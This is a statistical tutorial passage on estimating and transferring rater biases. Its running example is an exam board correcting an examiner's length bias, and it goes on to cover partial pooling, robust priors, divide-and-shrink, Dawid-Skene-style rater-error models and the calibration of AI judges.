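$$\text{remaining variance} = t_T^2\,(1 - r^2 L)$$

If the biases and errors follow bell curves, no other use of *s* predicts better on average.

Suppose the average bias is 0.2 in history and 0.1 in lab reports, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. Ana's 400 essays give a reliability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. Her measured bias of 0.5 is 0.3 above the history average. Multiplying this gap by the reliability reduces it to 0.27, because high measurements usually contain some upward chance error. If *r* is 0.8, her bias in lab reports should be about 0.22 above the average there, which gives a predicted bias of 0.32.

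The board then uses Ana's five lab comparisons by applying the shrinkage formula again, with the prediction in place of the average and the remaining variance in place of *t*². The remaining variance is 0.038, so her lab data get a weight of 0.038/(0.038 + 0.8), or about 5%. The final bias estimate is 0.36, and correcting for it lowers her 70% preference for the long report to 62%. Subtracting only the lab average would have given 68%, and subtracting her history bias unchanged would have given 59%.

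The history data help more when *r* and *L* are higher. If the link is weak, with *r* = 0.3 and *L* = 0.6 (the reliability Ana would have after about 67 history essays), *r*²*L* is 0.054, so knowing her history bias removes about 5% of the variance in personal bias on lab reports. The typical error falls from 0.300 to 0.292, a change too small to notice. With a strong link, *r* = 0.8 and *L* = 0.9, knowing her history bias removes 58% of the variance, and the typical error falls to 0.195.

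The formula squares the correlation but not the reliability, so a weak correlation is hard to make up for with more history data. If *r* is 0.3, even unlimited history data remove only 9% of the variance.

### When copying does harm

The board might be tempted to skip all this and subtract 0.5 from Ana's log-odds on lab reports. To see when that is a mistake, suppose both subjects have the same average bias and the same spread *t*. If the board carries over a fraction *k* of Ana's measured gap from the average, the expected squared error is

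$$t^2\left(1 - 2kr + \frac{k^2}{L}\right)$$

With *k* = 0, the board ignores her history data and subtracts the lab average, which gives an error of *t*². The error is smallest at *k* = *rL* and returns to *t*² at *k* = 2*rL*. Any *k* between 0 and 2*rL* is therefore better than ignoring the history data, and any larger *k* is worse.

Copying the raw estimate means setting *k* to 1. This beats subtracting the average only if the correlation *r* exceeds 1/(2*L*), where *L* is the reliability. The correlation must be above 0.56 when the reliability is 0.9, and above 0.83 when it is 0.6. If the reliability is 0.5 or less, copying never beats subtracting the average, even when the true biases in the two domains are identical apart from a constant.

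With the strong link, copying leaves an error of 0.51*t*², not much above the best possible 0.42*t*². With the weak link, it leaves 2.07*t*², more than twice the error of subtracting the average. Any difference between the average biases adds its square to the error from copying. With the averages of 0.2 and 0.1 used above, copying over the weak link gives an expected squared error of 0.196, while leaving the lab judgments uncorrected gives 0.10, so copying would make Ana's verdicts less accurate.

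### What the borrowed estimate is worth

Another way to judge a borrowed estimate is to ask how many comparisons in the target domain would have taught the board as much. Let *v* be the noise variance of a single observation of the bias. With *n* such observations and no history data, partial pooling leaves a variance of *t*_T²/(1 + *n t*_T²/*v*). Setting this equal to *t*_T²(1 − *r*²*L*) and solving for *n* gives

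$$n = \frac{v}{t_T^2} \cdot \frac{r^2 L}{1 - r^2 L}$$

If the noise variance is ten times the variance between people, the weak link is worth about 0.6 of an observation in the target domain and the strong link about 14. With *r* = 0.3, even perfect knowledge of the source bias would be worth only about one observation.

In the examiners' case, *v* is about 4 and *t*_T² is 0.09, a ratio of about 44, so the same links are worth about 2.5 and 60 comparisons. The borrowed information looks more valuable here because each comparison reveals so little. But the board also has less to correct when examiners differ this little.

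These must be anchored observations, such as comparisons with padded copies. If padded copies are easy to make, collecting 60 more comparisons may take less work than finding out whether *r* is really 0.8.

### Learning the correlation and the averages

The board can't estimate *r* from Ana's data alone, because one person supplies only one pair of biases. It needs other examiners who resemble Ana and whose bias it has measured in both subjects. If they are all history specialists and Ana is a chemist, their correlation may not apply to her.

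If the measurement errors in the two subjects are independent, they lower the measured correlation to about

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,\sqrt{L_S\,L_T}$$

where *L*_S and *L*_T are the reliabilities in the source and the target. Charles Spearman proposed the remedy in 1904, which is to divide the measured correlation by √(*L*_S*L*_T). With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 the square root is 0.73, so a measured correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a true one of 0.3.

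Dividing by 0.73 to correct the correlation also enlarges its uncertainty, and in a small sample the corrected figure can exceed 1. If the researchers underestimate the reliabilities, they overestimate *r*. The errors in the two subjects may also be correlated. If each examiner judged both subjects in one sitting, and some were tired that day, the tiredness would affect their judgments in both subjects and raise the measured correlation, even without a lasting link between the biases.

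The board can avoid part of this by fitting a regression line that predicts measured lab bias from measured history bias, using examiners measured in both subjects. Noise in the lab measurements scatters the points but doesn't tilt the line, whereas noise in the history measurements flattens it by the factor *L*. The slope is therefore *r*(*t*_T/*t*_S)*L*, the number the board needs for its prediction. This works only for a new examiner whose history estimate is about as reliable as the others', because an estimate based on 40 history essays requires a flatter line than one based on 400.

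Estimating *r* precisely can take hundreds of examiners. The standard error of a measured correlation ρ from *N* people is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√(*N* − 1), and dividing by √(*L*_S*L*_T) enlarges it. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the true *r* is 0.3. With 50 examiners, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation would run from about −0.06 to 0.66. To estimate *r* to within ±0.1, the board would need about 670 examiners, or about 320 if *r* is 0.8.

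The board can get by with much less precision than that. Using a wrong value of *r* adds an error proportional to the square of the mistake, so borrowing still helps as long as the value used lies between zero and twice the true *r*. Averaged over repeated samples, borrowing is more accurate than ignoring the history data once the standard error of the estimated *r* is smaller than the true *r*. That takes about 20 examiners if the true *r* is 0.3, and only a handful if it is 0.8. These counts assume the reliabilities are known. In practice the board has to estimate them too, so it should expect to need more examiners and should shrink an imprecise estimate of *r* toward zero.

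The average lab bias *m*_T takes much less data to estimate. Fifty examiners with 67 padded lab reports each would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. These data would barely help distinguish an *r* of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but the board could already use them to subtract the part of the bias that examiners share.

### Priors that can let go

Even a well-estimated correlation describes examiners in general, and Ana may be an exception. Statisticians who analyze clinical trials have a similar problem when they add patients from an earlier trial to a small control group. The earlier patients may have been sicker, or doctors may have treated them differently. Two common solutions are priors (starting assumptions about an unknown quantity) that give the old data less weight when the old and new data disagree.

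A *commensurate prior* centers the new quantity on the old one and has the model estimate the variance of the gap between them. If the old and new data agree, the estimated variance is small and the model borrows heavily from the old data. Ana's data alone provide only one gap from which to estimate this variance. Her measured biases of 0.5 and 1.39 differ by 0.89, with a standard error of 0.9, so the true gap could easily be zero or twice the measured one. The result will therefore depend largely on what the analyst assumed about the variance at the start.

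We can estimate the variance of the gap from other examiners' biases in both subjects. If the biases in each subject have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same average, the variance of the gap is 0.18(1 − *r*), which is 0.036 when the correlation *r* is 0.8 and 0.126 when it is 0.3. Estimating this variance is therefore another way to estimate *r*.

A *robust mixture prior* combines two predictions. For Ana, the board might give 80% probability to the prediction from her history essays (0.32, with a variance of 0.038) and 20% to a vague prediction of 0.1 with a variance of 1. When lab data arrive, the board shifts probability toward the prediction under which those data were more likely.

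Suppose Ana judges 67 padded lab reports and picks the padded copy only 24 times, which puts her lab bias at about −0.58. The prediction from her history essays made this result very unlikely, so the probability of the vague prediction rises from 20% to 79%. The combined estimate of her bias is −0.44. Without the vague prediction it would have been −0.03, because the model would still have given the history essays heavy weight.

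With only five lab comparisons, the safeguard has little effect. Ana's four padded choices out of five move the probability of the vague prediction from 20% to 18%. A mixture prior protects people whose target data are good enough to contradict the borrowed estimate, but they need to borrow least. When there are very few data, the board has to protect Ana mainly by starting with a modest *r*.

### Divide-and-shrink

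A simpler safeguard is to test whether the two estimates differ significantly and pool them only if they don't. But in *Divide-and-shrink*, Wang and Lin (2026) proved that when several quantities have equal, independent errors, any significance threshold leaves some difference between source and target for which this method is worse than using the target data alone. This happens when the difference is large enough to matter but too small for the test to detect.

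Suppose Ana's true bias is 0.5 in history and 0.15 in lab reports, and the board has her 67 padded lab reports. The standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so the two estimates must differ by at least 0.52 to be significantly different at the 5% level. The test will miss the true difference of 0.35 about three times in four. When it does, the board averages the two estimates according to their precision, which gives the history essays 86% of the weight and makes the result about 0.30 too high. The lab estimate alone would typically be off by 0.24.

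Wang and Lin's own method avoids the choice between pooling and not pooling. It splits a set of target-domain estimates into two parts, the precision-weighted average of the source and target estimates and the remainder left after subtracting that average from the target estimates. It then shrinks each part toward zero by its own James-Stein factor and adds the results. If the remainder is small relative to its noise, its factor falls to zero and the final estimates depend only on the pooled average. If the remainder is large, its factor stays near 1 and the final estimates are close to the target estimates.

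Suppose we measure five of Ana's biases, such as favoring length, neat formatting and the first report in a pair, each with a sampling variance of 0.06 in lab reports and 0.01 in history. If each measured bias differs by 0.1 between the subjects, the method discards all of the difference. If each differs by 0.5, the method keeps 83% of it.

Wang and Lin proved that this method's total expected squared error is never higher than that of using the target data alone, however much the source and target differ. This guarantee is stronger than any partial pooling can offer, because it doesn't require the board to know *r*. But the proof requires estimates that are normally distributed, either exactly or in large samples. Log-odds from five comparisons are far from normally distributed, and they are infinite whenever Ana makes the same choice all five times.

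The guarantee also does not help with a single bias. The amount of shrinkage depends on the sum of the sampling variances minus twice the largest one. With one or two quantities, this difference is zero or less, so the method does not shrink the estimates. If the board cares only about Ana's lean toward length, divide-and-shrink returns the lab estimate of 1.39 unchanged. The board could get some shrinkage by estimating many examiners' length biases together, but the guarantee would then cover the examiners' total error rather than Ana's own.

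The gains can be large when there are many quantities to estimate. Wang and Lin used US birth records from 2015 to estimate how 25 variables, such as the mother's smoking, relate to infant death among babies of Southeast Asian mothers. About 0.4% of the roughly 50,000 babies in this target group died. The sources were the much larger groups of babies with Black and White mothers. In 200 resampled datasets, the scaled error was 3.39 with the target group alone, 3.01 with straightforward pooling and 1.83 with divide-and-shrink. The 95% confidence intervals from straightforward pooling were misleading, since they contained the true value only 25% of the time. Those from divide-and-shrink contained it 92% of the time.

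### Borrowed corrections in AI judges

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers. These judges need correcting too, and large experiments are easier to run on them than on human examiners. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often a correction learned on one kind of task does harm on another. Eight small open models judged answers in eight domains, including mathematics, computer code and summaries, and gave a probability that each answer was correct. For each model, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 items from each domain and applied it to the other seven, making 448 transfers in all. For comparison, they also fitted corrections on 16 labeled items from the target domain.

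They mainly used two corrections. *Temperature scaling* divides the judge's log-odds by one fitted number, which makes the judge more or less confident. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Without correction, the score averaged 0.414.

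| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target items | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target items | −0.171 | 9% |

Most borrowed corrections helped, mainly because these judges were so badly calibrated that almost any reduction in confidence improved their estimates. Borrowing worked less well for better judges. For four stronger models, Platt scaling from another domain increased the error in 55% of transfers and on average. Much of the harm probably comes from the constant that Platt scaling adds, which partly reflects how often answers in the source domain are right. *m*_S plays a similar role for the examiners, so copying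 it into a new subject is risky for the same reason.

Sixteen target labels did slightly better than all the borrowed data, but the uncertainty is large because there were only eight judges and eight domains. The interval for the 9% figure runs from 0% to 24%, and the interval for the 17% figure runs from 3% to 37%. No method combined source and target labels, so the experiment compares copying with no pooling but does not test partial pooling.

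Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between the source and target domains could serve as a warning sign of harmful transfers. This gap's correlation with the change in error after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They proved that a borrowed correction can be perfect in one target domain and badly wrong in another, even when the two domains have identical judge scores and the same accuracy gap.

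*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, May 2026) proposes using partial pooling to carry a bias estimate into a new domain. Its domains are the rubrics on which an AI judge scores answers, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The judge may be harsh on one rubric and lenient on another. For each rubric, the statistical model predicts the human score as α + β times the judge's score. It treats the rubrics' values of α and β as draws from bell curves and estimates the curves' centers and spreads from all the rubrics together. A new rubric with only five human-scored answers would then start from the judge's typical α and β and move away from them as more scores arrive. This method pools across rubrics instead of people and needs several rubrics to estimate the spreads, so it wouldn't work for Ana, who has only two subjects.

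Morandi's experiment doesn't test any of this pooling, because it used only one rubric. It covered 1,700 AI answers, with GPT-4's scores from 1 to 5 in place of human ratings. The biased judge was a formula that lowered each GPT-4 score, compressed the range, and added a curved distortion, a bonus for some wordy answers and random noise. Morandi fitted the linear correction on 100 or 1,500 answers and tested it on 200 others.

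| Correction | Average error, fitted on 100 answers | Average error, fitted on 1,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Linear (α and β) | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Flexible neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

A linear correction fitted to 100 answers halved the judge's error. Adding 1,400 more answers didn't improve it, because a straight line can't fit a curved distortion. Fifty repetitions with new random noise gave the same pattern, with average errors of 0.387 for 100 answers and 0.384 for 1,500. Morandi estimates that the linear correction improves little after 30 to 50 answers, so borrowing from other rubrics could matter only for a rubric with fewer than that.

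Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found similarly fast learning with real AI judges and human ratings. Across five datasets, corrections fitted on all the available ratings were only 4.3% more accurate than corrections fitted on a tenth of them. The exception was a dataset in which every item has its own rubric, and no method was as accurate there as it was elsewhere. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each rubric so that real differences between rubrics aren't averaged away. As of November 2026, they list fitting one correction jointly across different rubrics as an open problem.

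## Dawid-Skene and other models of rater error

The corrections described so far need an anchor, such as padded copies or answers that humans have scored. When several people label the same items, an analyst can sometimes estimate each person's errors without an anchor by assuming that everyone is trying to report the same truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents such a method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer is often unavailable. Most later models of rater error build on it.

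### How the Dawid-Skene model works

Each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for every possible true label, and the row gives the chance that the rater will answer with each of the available labels when that one is true. The model also assumes that raters err independently once the truth is fixed. If a lab report is flawed and Ben misses the flaw, Chloe is no more likely to miss it too. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) states the assumption formally. In slightly different notation, the chance of seeing the labels *y*₁ to *y*_M from M raters is

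$$P(y_1, \dots, y_M) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{M} \theta_j(k, y_j)$$

Here π_k is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and θ_j(*k*, *y*_j) is the chance that rater *j* answers *y*_j when the true label is *k*.

Suppose the exam board asks Ana, Ben and Chloe to label lab reports as sound or flawed. Half of the reports are flawed, and Ana overuses the label "flawed":

| Examiner | Calls a flawed report flawed | Calls a sound report flawed |
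|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 50% |
| Ben | 70% | 30% |
| Chloe | 70% | 30% |

The board doesn't know these figures at the start. An algorithm called *expectation-maximization* (EM) estimates them by alternating between two steps, often starting from a majority vote.

The expectation step treats the current confusion matrices as correct and computes the probability that each report is flawed. Suppose Ana calls a report sound while Ben and Chloe call it flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of these three labels is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0245. If it is sound, the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045. The probability that the report is flawed is therefore 0.0245/(0.0245 + 0.045), or 35%.

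The maximization step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates the matrices by counting. This report counts as 0.35 of a flawed report and 0.65 of a sound one. If the reports Ana rated add up to 200 flawed ones, and she called 190 of those flawed, the top left entry in her matrix becomes 95%. The step also updates the estimated share of flawed reports. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the observed labels most likely.

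In the example, the model's conclusion matches Ana's rather than her two colleagues', although she has the obvious bias. She calls half of all sound reports flawed, so a "flawed" verdict from her multiplies the odds that the report is flawed by only 1.9 (0.95/0.5). But she calls only 5% of flawed reports sound, so a "sound" verdict from her divides the odds by 10 (0.5/0.05). Ben's and Chloe's "flawed" verdicts together multiply the odds by only 5.4.

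A model with one accuracy per rater can give Ana's labels more or less weight overall, but it can't treat one label as stronger evidence than the other. Ana is right about 72.5% of the reports, so under this model each label would change the odds by a factor of 2.6, and the same report would have a 67% chance of being flawed.

### What replaces the anchor

The model needs at least three raters. Two raters using two labels produce four frequencies, only three of which are free to vary because they add up to 100%. The model has five unknowns (the share of flawed items and two error rates for each rater). With three raters, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns.

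Even then the estimates can be fragile. In the example, 1,000 reports would not be enough to tell reliably whether 50% or 60% of them were flawed, and using 60% instead of 50% would lower the estimate of how often Ana calls sound reports flawed from 50% to 45%. These two solutions differ mainly in how often all three examiners would agree, beyond what their agreement in pairs would predict. Three-way patterns like this are hard to estimate accurately, and *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* warns that methods that rely on them may perform poorly when annotations are scarce.

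More data doesn't fix a second problem. If we swap the names of the two true labels and reverse every examiner's matrix to match, the model fits exactly as well, but the examiners now come out as mostly wrong. This is a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed preferences, and the solution is again an assumption. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) rule out raters who are more likely to give a label when it is false than when it is true. The model's anchor is therefore the assumption that raters share a truth and usually do better than chance at finding it.

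### Raters with few labels

A full confusion matrix takes many labels to estimate. For *K* categories, it has *K*(*K* − 1) free parameters per rater (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013, *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*). On a five-point scale that is 20 parameters, far too many to estimate for someone who has rated only five reports.

Hierarchical versions of the model deal with this by partial pooling. They treat each entry of a rater's matrix, on a log-odds scale, as a draw from a bell curve that describes the whole population of raters. The software estimates the center and width of each curve along with the model's other parameters. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes the result as a compromise between giving every rater a separate matrix and treating them all as one rater.

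In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested these models on four language datasets with reference answers from experts. Paid online workers labeled the first three, which involved choosing the meaning of a word, judging whether one sentence implies another, and putting two events in order. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players label what phrases in a text refer to.

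| Dataset | Raters | Median items per rater | Majority vote correct | Dawid-Skene correct | Hierarchical version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 34 | 20 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Sentence implication | 164 | 20 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Order of events | 76 | 16 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Phrase Detectives | 294 | 13 | 88% | 94% | 89% |

Pooling barely improved accuracy on the first three datasets, where around ten people had labeled every item and even a majority vote did well. It helped more with predicting labels that the researchers had held back. On word meaning, the hierarchical version gave a typical item's held-back labels about 1.75 times the probability that plain Dawid-Skene did. Plain Dawid-Skene had *overfitted*, meaning that its estimates of people's lasting habits reflected chance patterns in small samples.

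On Phrase Detectives, pooling raised the error rate from 6% to 11%. Paun and colleagues attribute this to the mix of players. A handful of very good players made most of the annotations, and a large number of much weaker players made the rest. A single bell curve describes two such groups badly because its center can lie where there are few players. Paun and colleagues suggest that a population curve with more than one peak might work better. For the exam board, borrowing from "examiners in general" is therefore risky if Ana's colleagues fall into distinct types, even if she has hundreds of colleagues.

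In the same data, a full matrix reveals how individual players erred. Seven players had confessed to spamming, and the typical one was still correct 55% of the time because "new to the text" is the right answer for most phrases. One of them gave that answer at least 92% of the time whatever the truth was. Dawid-Skene ignores this player's labels without any special rule, because an answer that someone gives regardless of the truth doesn't change the odds. A good player from the same game had a specific weakness, and answered "new to the text" for 21% of phrases that state a property.

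MACE, another model in the comparison, assumes that a rater either gives the true label or picks a label out of personal habit. With two labels, this can describe Ana perfectly, as a rater who gives the true label 45% of the time and otherwise says "flawed" about 91% of the time. With four labels, it cannot represent the good player's tendency to confuse one particular pair. MACE still scored 93% on Phrase Detectives, so this limitation reduced accuracy only slightly there.

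Hierarchical models also make the result depend less on the analyst's starting assumptions. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) compared models of how well annotators identify species in recordings. With few annotations, the hierarchical models generally did significantly better across different starting assumptions, while the other models were sensitive to those assumptions. When data were very sparse, a simpler hierarchical model that ignored which species tend to occur together estimated annotators' skill better than one that modeled this correctly.

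### Items that are hard for everyone

Dawid-Skene treats every flawed report as equally easy to recognize. Han and colleagues tested this assumption on two datasets. Five dentists had checked roughly 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay, and nearly 200 online workers had judged sentence pairs. In both datasets, the fitted model predicted more split votes than actually occurred.

Their own models give each item a difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct label is logistic(ability − difficulty), with separate abilities for recognizing positive and negative items. The best predictions on both datasets came from a version that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate good raters from bad ones. Adding a chance of guessing correctly didn't help. None of the models reproduced the online workers' individual ratings well, and Han and colleagues note that each of those workers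 gave far fewer ratings and that more of them were careless.

A rater's confusion matrix changes with the difficulty of the items, even if the rater doesn't change. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the difficulty is 0, but only 62% of the time when it is 1.5. If Ana finds flaws in lab reports harder to spot than flaws in history essays, the board shouldn't copy her error rates from one to the other. It might be able to carry over her ability, but only if it measures the difficulty of both kinds of item on one scale.

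### Crowd-BT and choices between two options

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. This is η, the chance that the rater agrees with the true preference in a pair. If *p* is the Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, the rater chooses A with probability

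$$\eta\,p + (1 - \eta)(1 - p)$$

A perfect rater has an η of 1, which reduces the model to ordinary Bradley-Terry. Someone who answers at random has an η of 0.5, so the formula gives 50% whatever *p* is, and their choices have no effect on the ranking. Someone who has misread the instructions and always picks the worse option has an η of 0, and the model uses their choices in reverse.

Having few judgments causes trouble here too. If one group of items never loses to another, moving the two groups further apart always improves the model's fit, so the estimates grow without limit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one. They also wrote a procedure for choosing which rater should judge which pair next, and in their tests on real data it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labeling cost.

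But η can't represent a bias like Ana's lean toward length. Suppose an unbiased examiner would choose the better of two lab reports 73% of the time, and Ana's lean toward the longer report is 1 in log-odds. She picks the better report 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter, or 69% overall if both cases are equally common. Crowd-BT would estimate her η at about 0.91, the value for a slightly careless examiner. It would give equal weight to her choices of long and short reports, although her choice of a short one is much better evidence of quality.

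### When people rightly disagree

All these models, like the one in *BA-DPO*, assume that each item has a true label or value that is the same for every rater. This assumption is reasonable for tooth decay but doubtful when the board wants to know what Ana herself prefers.

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Crowd-BT formula to the votes used to train AI models. The method calculates the chance that each vote matches a collective preference and uses it as a weight in training. Suppose the model currently estimates a 20% chance that the answer Ana chose is the collective favorite, and her estimated reliability is 0.7. The chance that her vote matches the collective preference is then 0.2 × 0.7/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 37%. The training step gives a weight of 37% to the answer she chose and 63% to the one she rejected.

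Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people can legitimately disagree, but say that these disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm designed to find one preference. Their method raised AI models' win rates on two standard tests by up to 7.0%, so it may well be useful for that purpose. It would be a mistake to use it to correct Ana's own judgments, since it would replace her minority tastes with those of the majority.

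There are several ways to relax the assumption. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, a 2021 paper on annotator disagreement, predicts a distribution of labels for each item instead of a single true one. The distribution shows that people are divided, but the board can't tell from it which side Ana is on.

In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight mental health experts to rate possible answers to 57 questions about triage and documentation, many of which have more than one defensible answer. They assumed that most differences between experts were legitimate, because some clinicians are stricter than others. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each expert their own offset and a slope that multiplies the difference in value between two answers, but the values are the same for all eight experts. The model can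 therefore represent an expert who ranks the answers in an unusual order only as someone with a low or negative slope, much like a careless rater in Crowd-BT.

To correct one person's judgments, a model needs values that belong to that person and errors that depend on the conditions in which they judged. For person *p* choosing between A and B in condition *c*, this could be

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A = (v_{pA} - v_{pB}) + b_p\,x_c$$

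where *v* is the personal value of an option, *b*_p is the bias parameter, and *x*_c describes the condition. For an effect of order, *x*_c is 1 when A comes first and −1 when B does. Suppose Ana chooses report A 75% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. These are log-odds of 1.10 and 0.20. The midpoint, 0.65, is her preference, which corresponds to choosing A 66% of the time, and *b*_p is 0.45.

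Here several judgments by one person replace the several raters in Dawid-Skene, so the independence assumption applies to that person's judgments rather than to different raters. If Ana remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent, her two judgments will agree too often and the model will underestimate the effect of order. The board can reduce this problem by using different pairs in the two conditions, because *b*_p is the same for every pair. For the same reason, the board could also use her history essays.

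Five lab comparisons can't determine Ana's personal values for many reports, so those values need partial pooling too. We can write *v*_pA as report A's average value across all examiners plus a personal deviation. If the deviations have no spread, everyone shares the same values, as in Crowd-BT, but if the spread is large, other examiners' opinions are weak evidence of Ana's. The data can help estimate the spread only if enough examiners have judged the same reports in more than one condition. Otherwise the model can't distinguish an unusual preference from an unusual bias.

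In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used AI models to label business texts, and found that changing the wording of the instructions, the context or the model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A confusion matrix for a rater that sensitive would apply only to one set of instructions, so the board would have to estimate it again whenever the instructions changed. People's matrices can also change over time, for instance as they tire.

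### Whether rater quality carries across tasks

Companies that pay people to label data often have records of how each worker did on earlier jobs. Researchers have tried to use such records since at least 2013, when Mo, Zhong and Yang proposed cross-task crowdsourcing. *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization* (2013) describes ways to predict a worker's accuracy on a new task from their accuracy on past ones, without a description of the tasks. In *A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data*, Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2016) built a model that transfers estimates of worker quality between tasks and applied it to screening biomedical papers.

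In *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the gain from using people's accuracy in some domains to select workers for another. One group of 27 volunteers answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of elephants, clownfish and planes, and then about petunias. Another 35 volunteers worked on two kinds of flower and the red fox, and then on the Lenten rose, a third kind of flower. The task was to pick the seven people from the first group and the nine from the second who would be most accurate in the last domain. The researchers modeled each person's accuracies in the four domains as a draw from a joint normal distribution, and estimated the correlations between domains as answers came in.

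| Method of selection | Accuracy of those chosen, petunias | Accuracy of those chosen, Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal testing of everyone in the target domain | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Dropping the weaker half after each round of testing | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| The same, with records from other domains | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| The same, with records and a model of learning | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| Best possible choice | 91.4% | 100% |

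Records from other domains added one percentage point for petunias and about half a point for Lenten roses. For the roses, the method that used these records without a model of learning did slightly worse than testing everyone equally. These differences are too small to mean much with so few volunteers. A correlation of 0.3 estimated from 27 people has a standard error of about 0.18, even before allowing for noise in accuracies based on 20 questions per domain.

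Teaching had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues showed the volunteers the right answers after each batch of test questions. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 79% for petunias and from 65% to 85% for Lenten roses after ten questions. In simulations based on the petunia data, using other domains helped less as the number of test questions in the target domain grew, as partial pooling predicts.

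Accuracy differs from bias, so even a strong result here would only partly answer the board's question. Two workers who are each right 70% of the time can have opposite biases. Accuracy may also be correlated across domains because some people are generally attentive, and attentiveness doesn't determine whether someone favors long reports. To test whether biases carry over, researchers would need to estimate each person's confusion matrix in two domains and correlate the entries.

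### When raters share a bias

Suppose Ben and Chloe always prefer the longer of two lab reports, while Ana ignores length and judges quality well. If length and quality are unrelated, Dawid-Skene will fit their judgments perfectly by treating the longer report as always better, Ben and Chloe as never wrong, and Ana as answering at random. This happens because the model assumes that raters who agree more often than chance must be responding to the truth. More comparisons would only strengthen this conclusion.

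Using consensus as an anchor has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that when no expert is available, an analyst could treat a pair's answer as known if more than ten raters have judged the pair and at least 90% agree. If most raters overrate length, some of these answers will be wrong, and the raters without the bias will look unreliable.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study the problem in quality control, where someone has to decide whether to accept a label or pay for another check. In their main example, an annotator choosing between two chatbot answers prefers the longer one, and further judges (people or AI models) approve that choice. The judges may approve because the choice is right or because they also like long answers.

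For example, suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If five reviewers approve it and their errors are independent, the probability that it is right rises to 99.7%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve this label 90% of the time even if it is wrong. Five approvals then raise the probability only to 75%, and more approvals cannot raise it above that.

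JABER keeps a probability for every combination of "right or wrong" and "shared bias or none". Separate probabilities for the two questions would not show how they are related. After the five approvals, the label has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the reviewers have a 38% chance of having no shared bias. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance that the label is wrong and the reviewers are unbiased, in which case another review would probably catch the error. The actual chance is 0.1%, because five unbiased reviewers would hardly ever all approve a wrong label. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared bias, so another review of the same kind is a waste of money.

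At each step JABER can accept the label, ask for another review, obtain a fresh label, send the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. It compares the costs and likely results of these actions several steps ahead. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that methods that assume independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label, and work out when a fresh label can settle a question that further reviews cannot.

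In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, keeping joint probabilities instead of separate ones lowered total expected loss by an average of 4.65%. Planning several steps ahead lowered it by 10.05% compared with looking one step ahead. In a test with real AI models on FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, JABER made no labeling errors and cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities.

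The proof that JABER's decisions are the best possible assumes the user knows how likely the shared bias is and how strongly it affects reviewers, so the exam board would still have to measure both with an anchor such as padded copies. JABER also assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better. It could therefore help the board decide how much weight to give its examiners' agreement, but not whether a shared liking for length is a bias or a preference.

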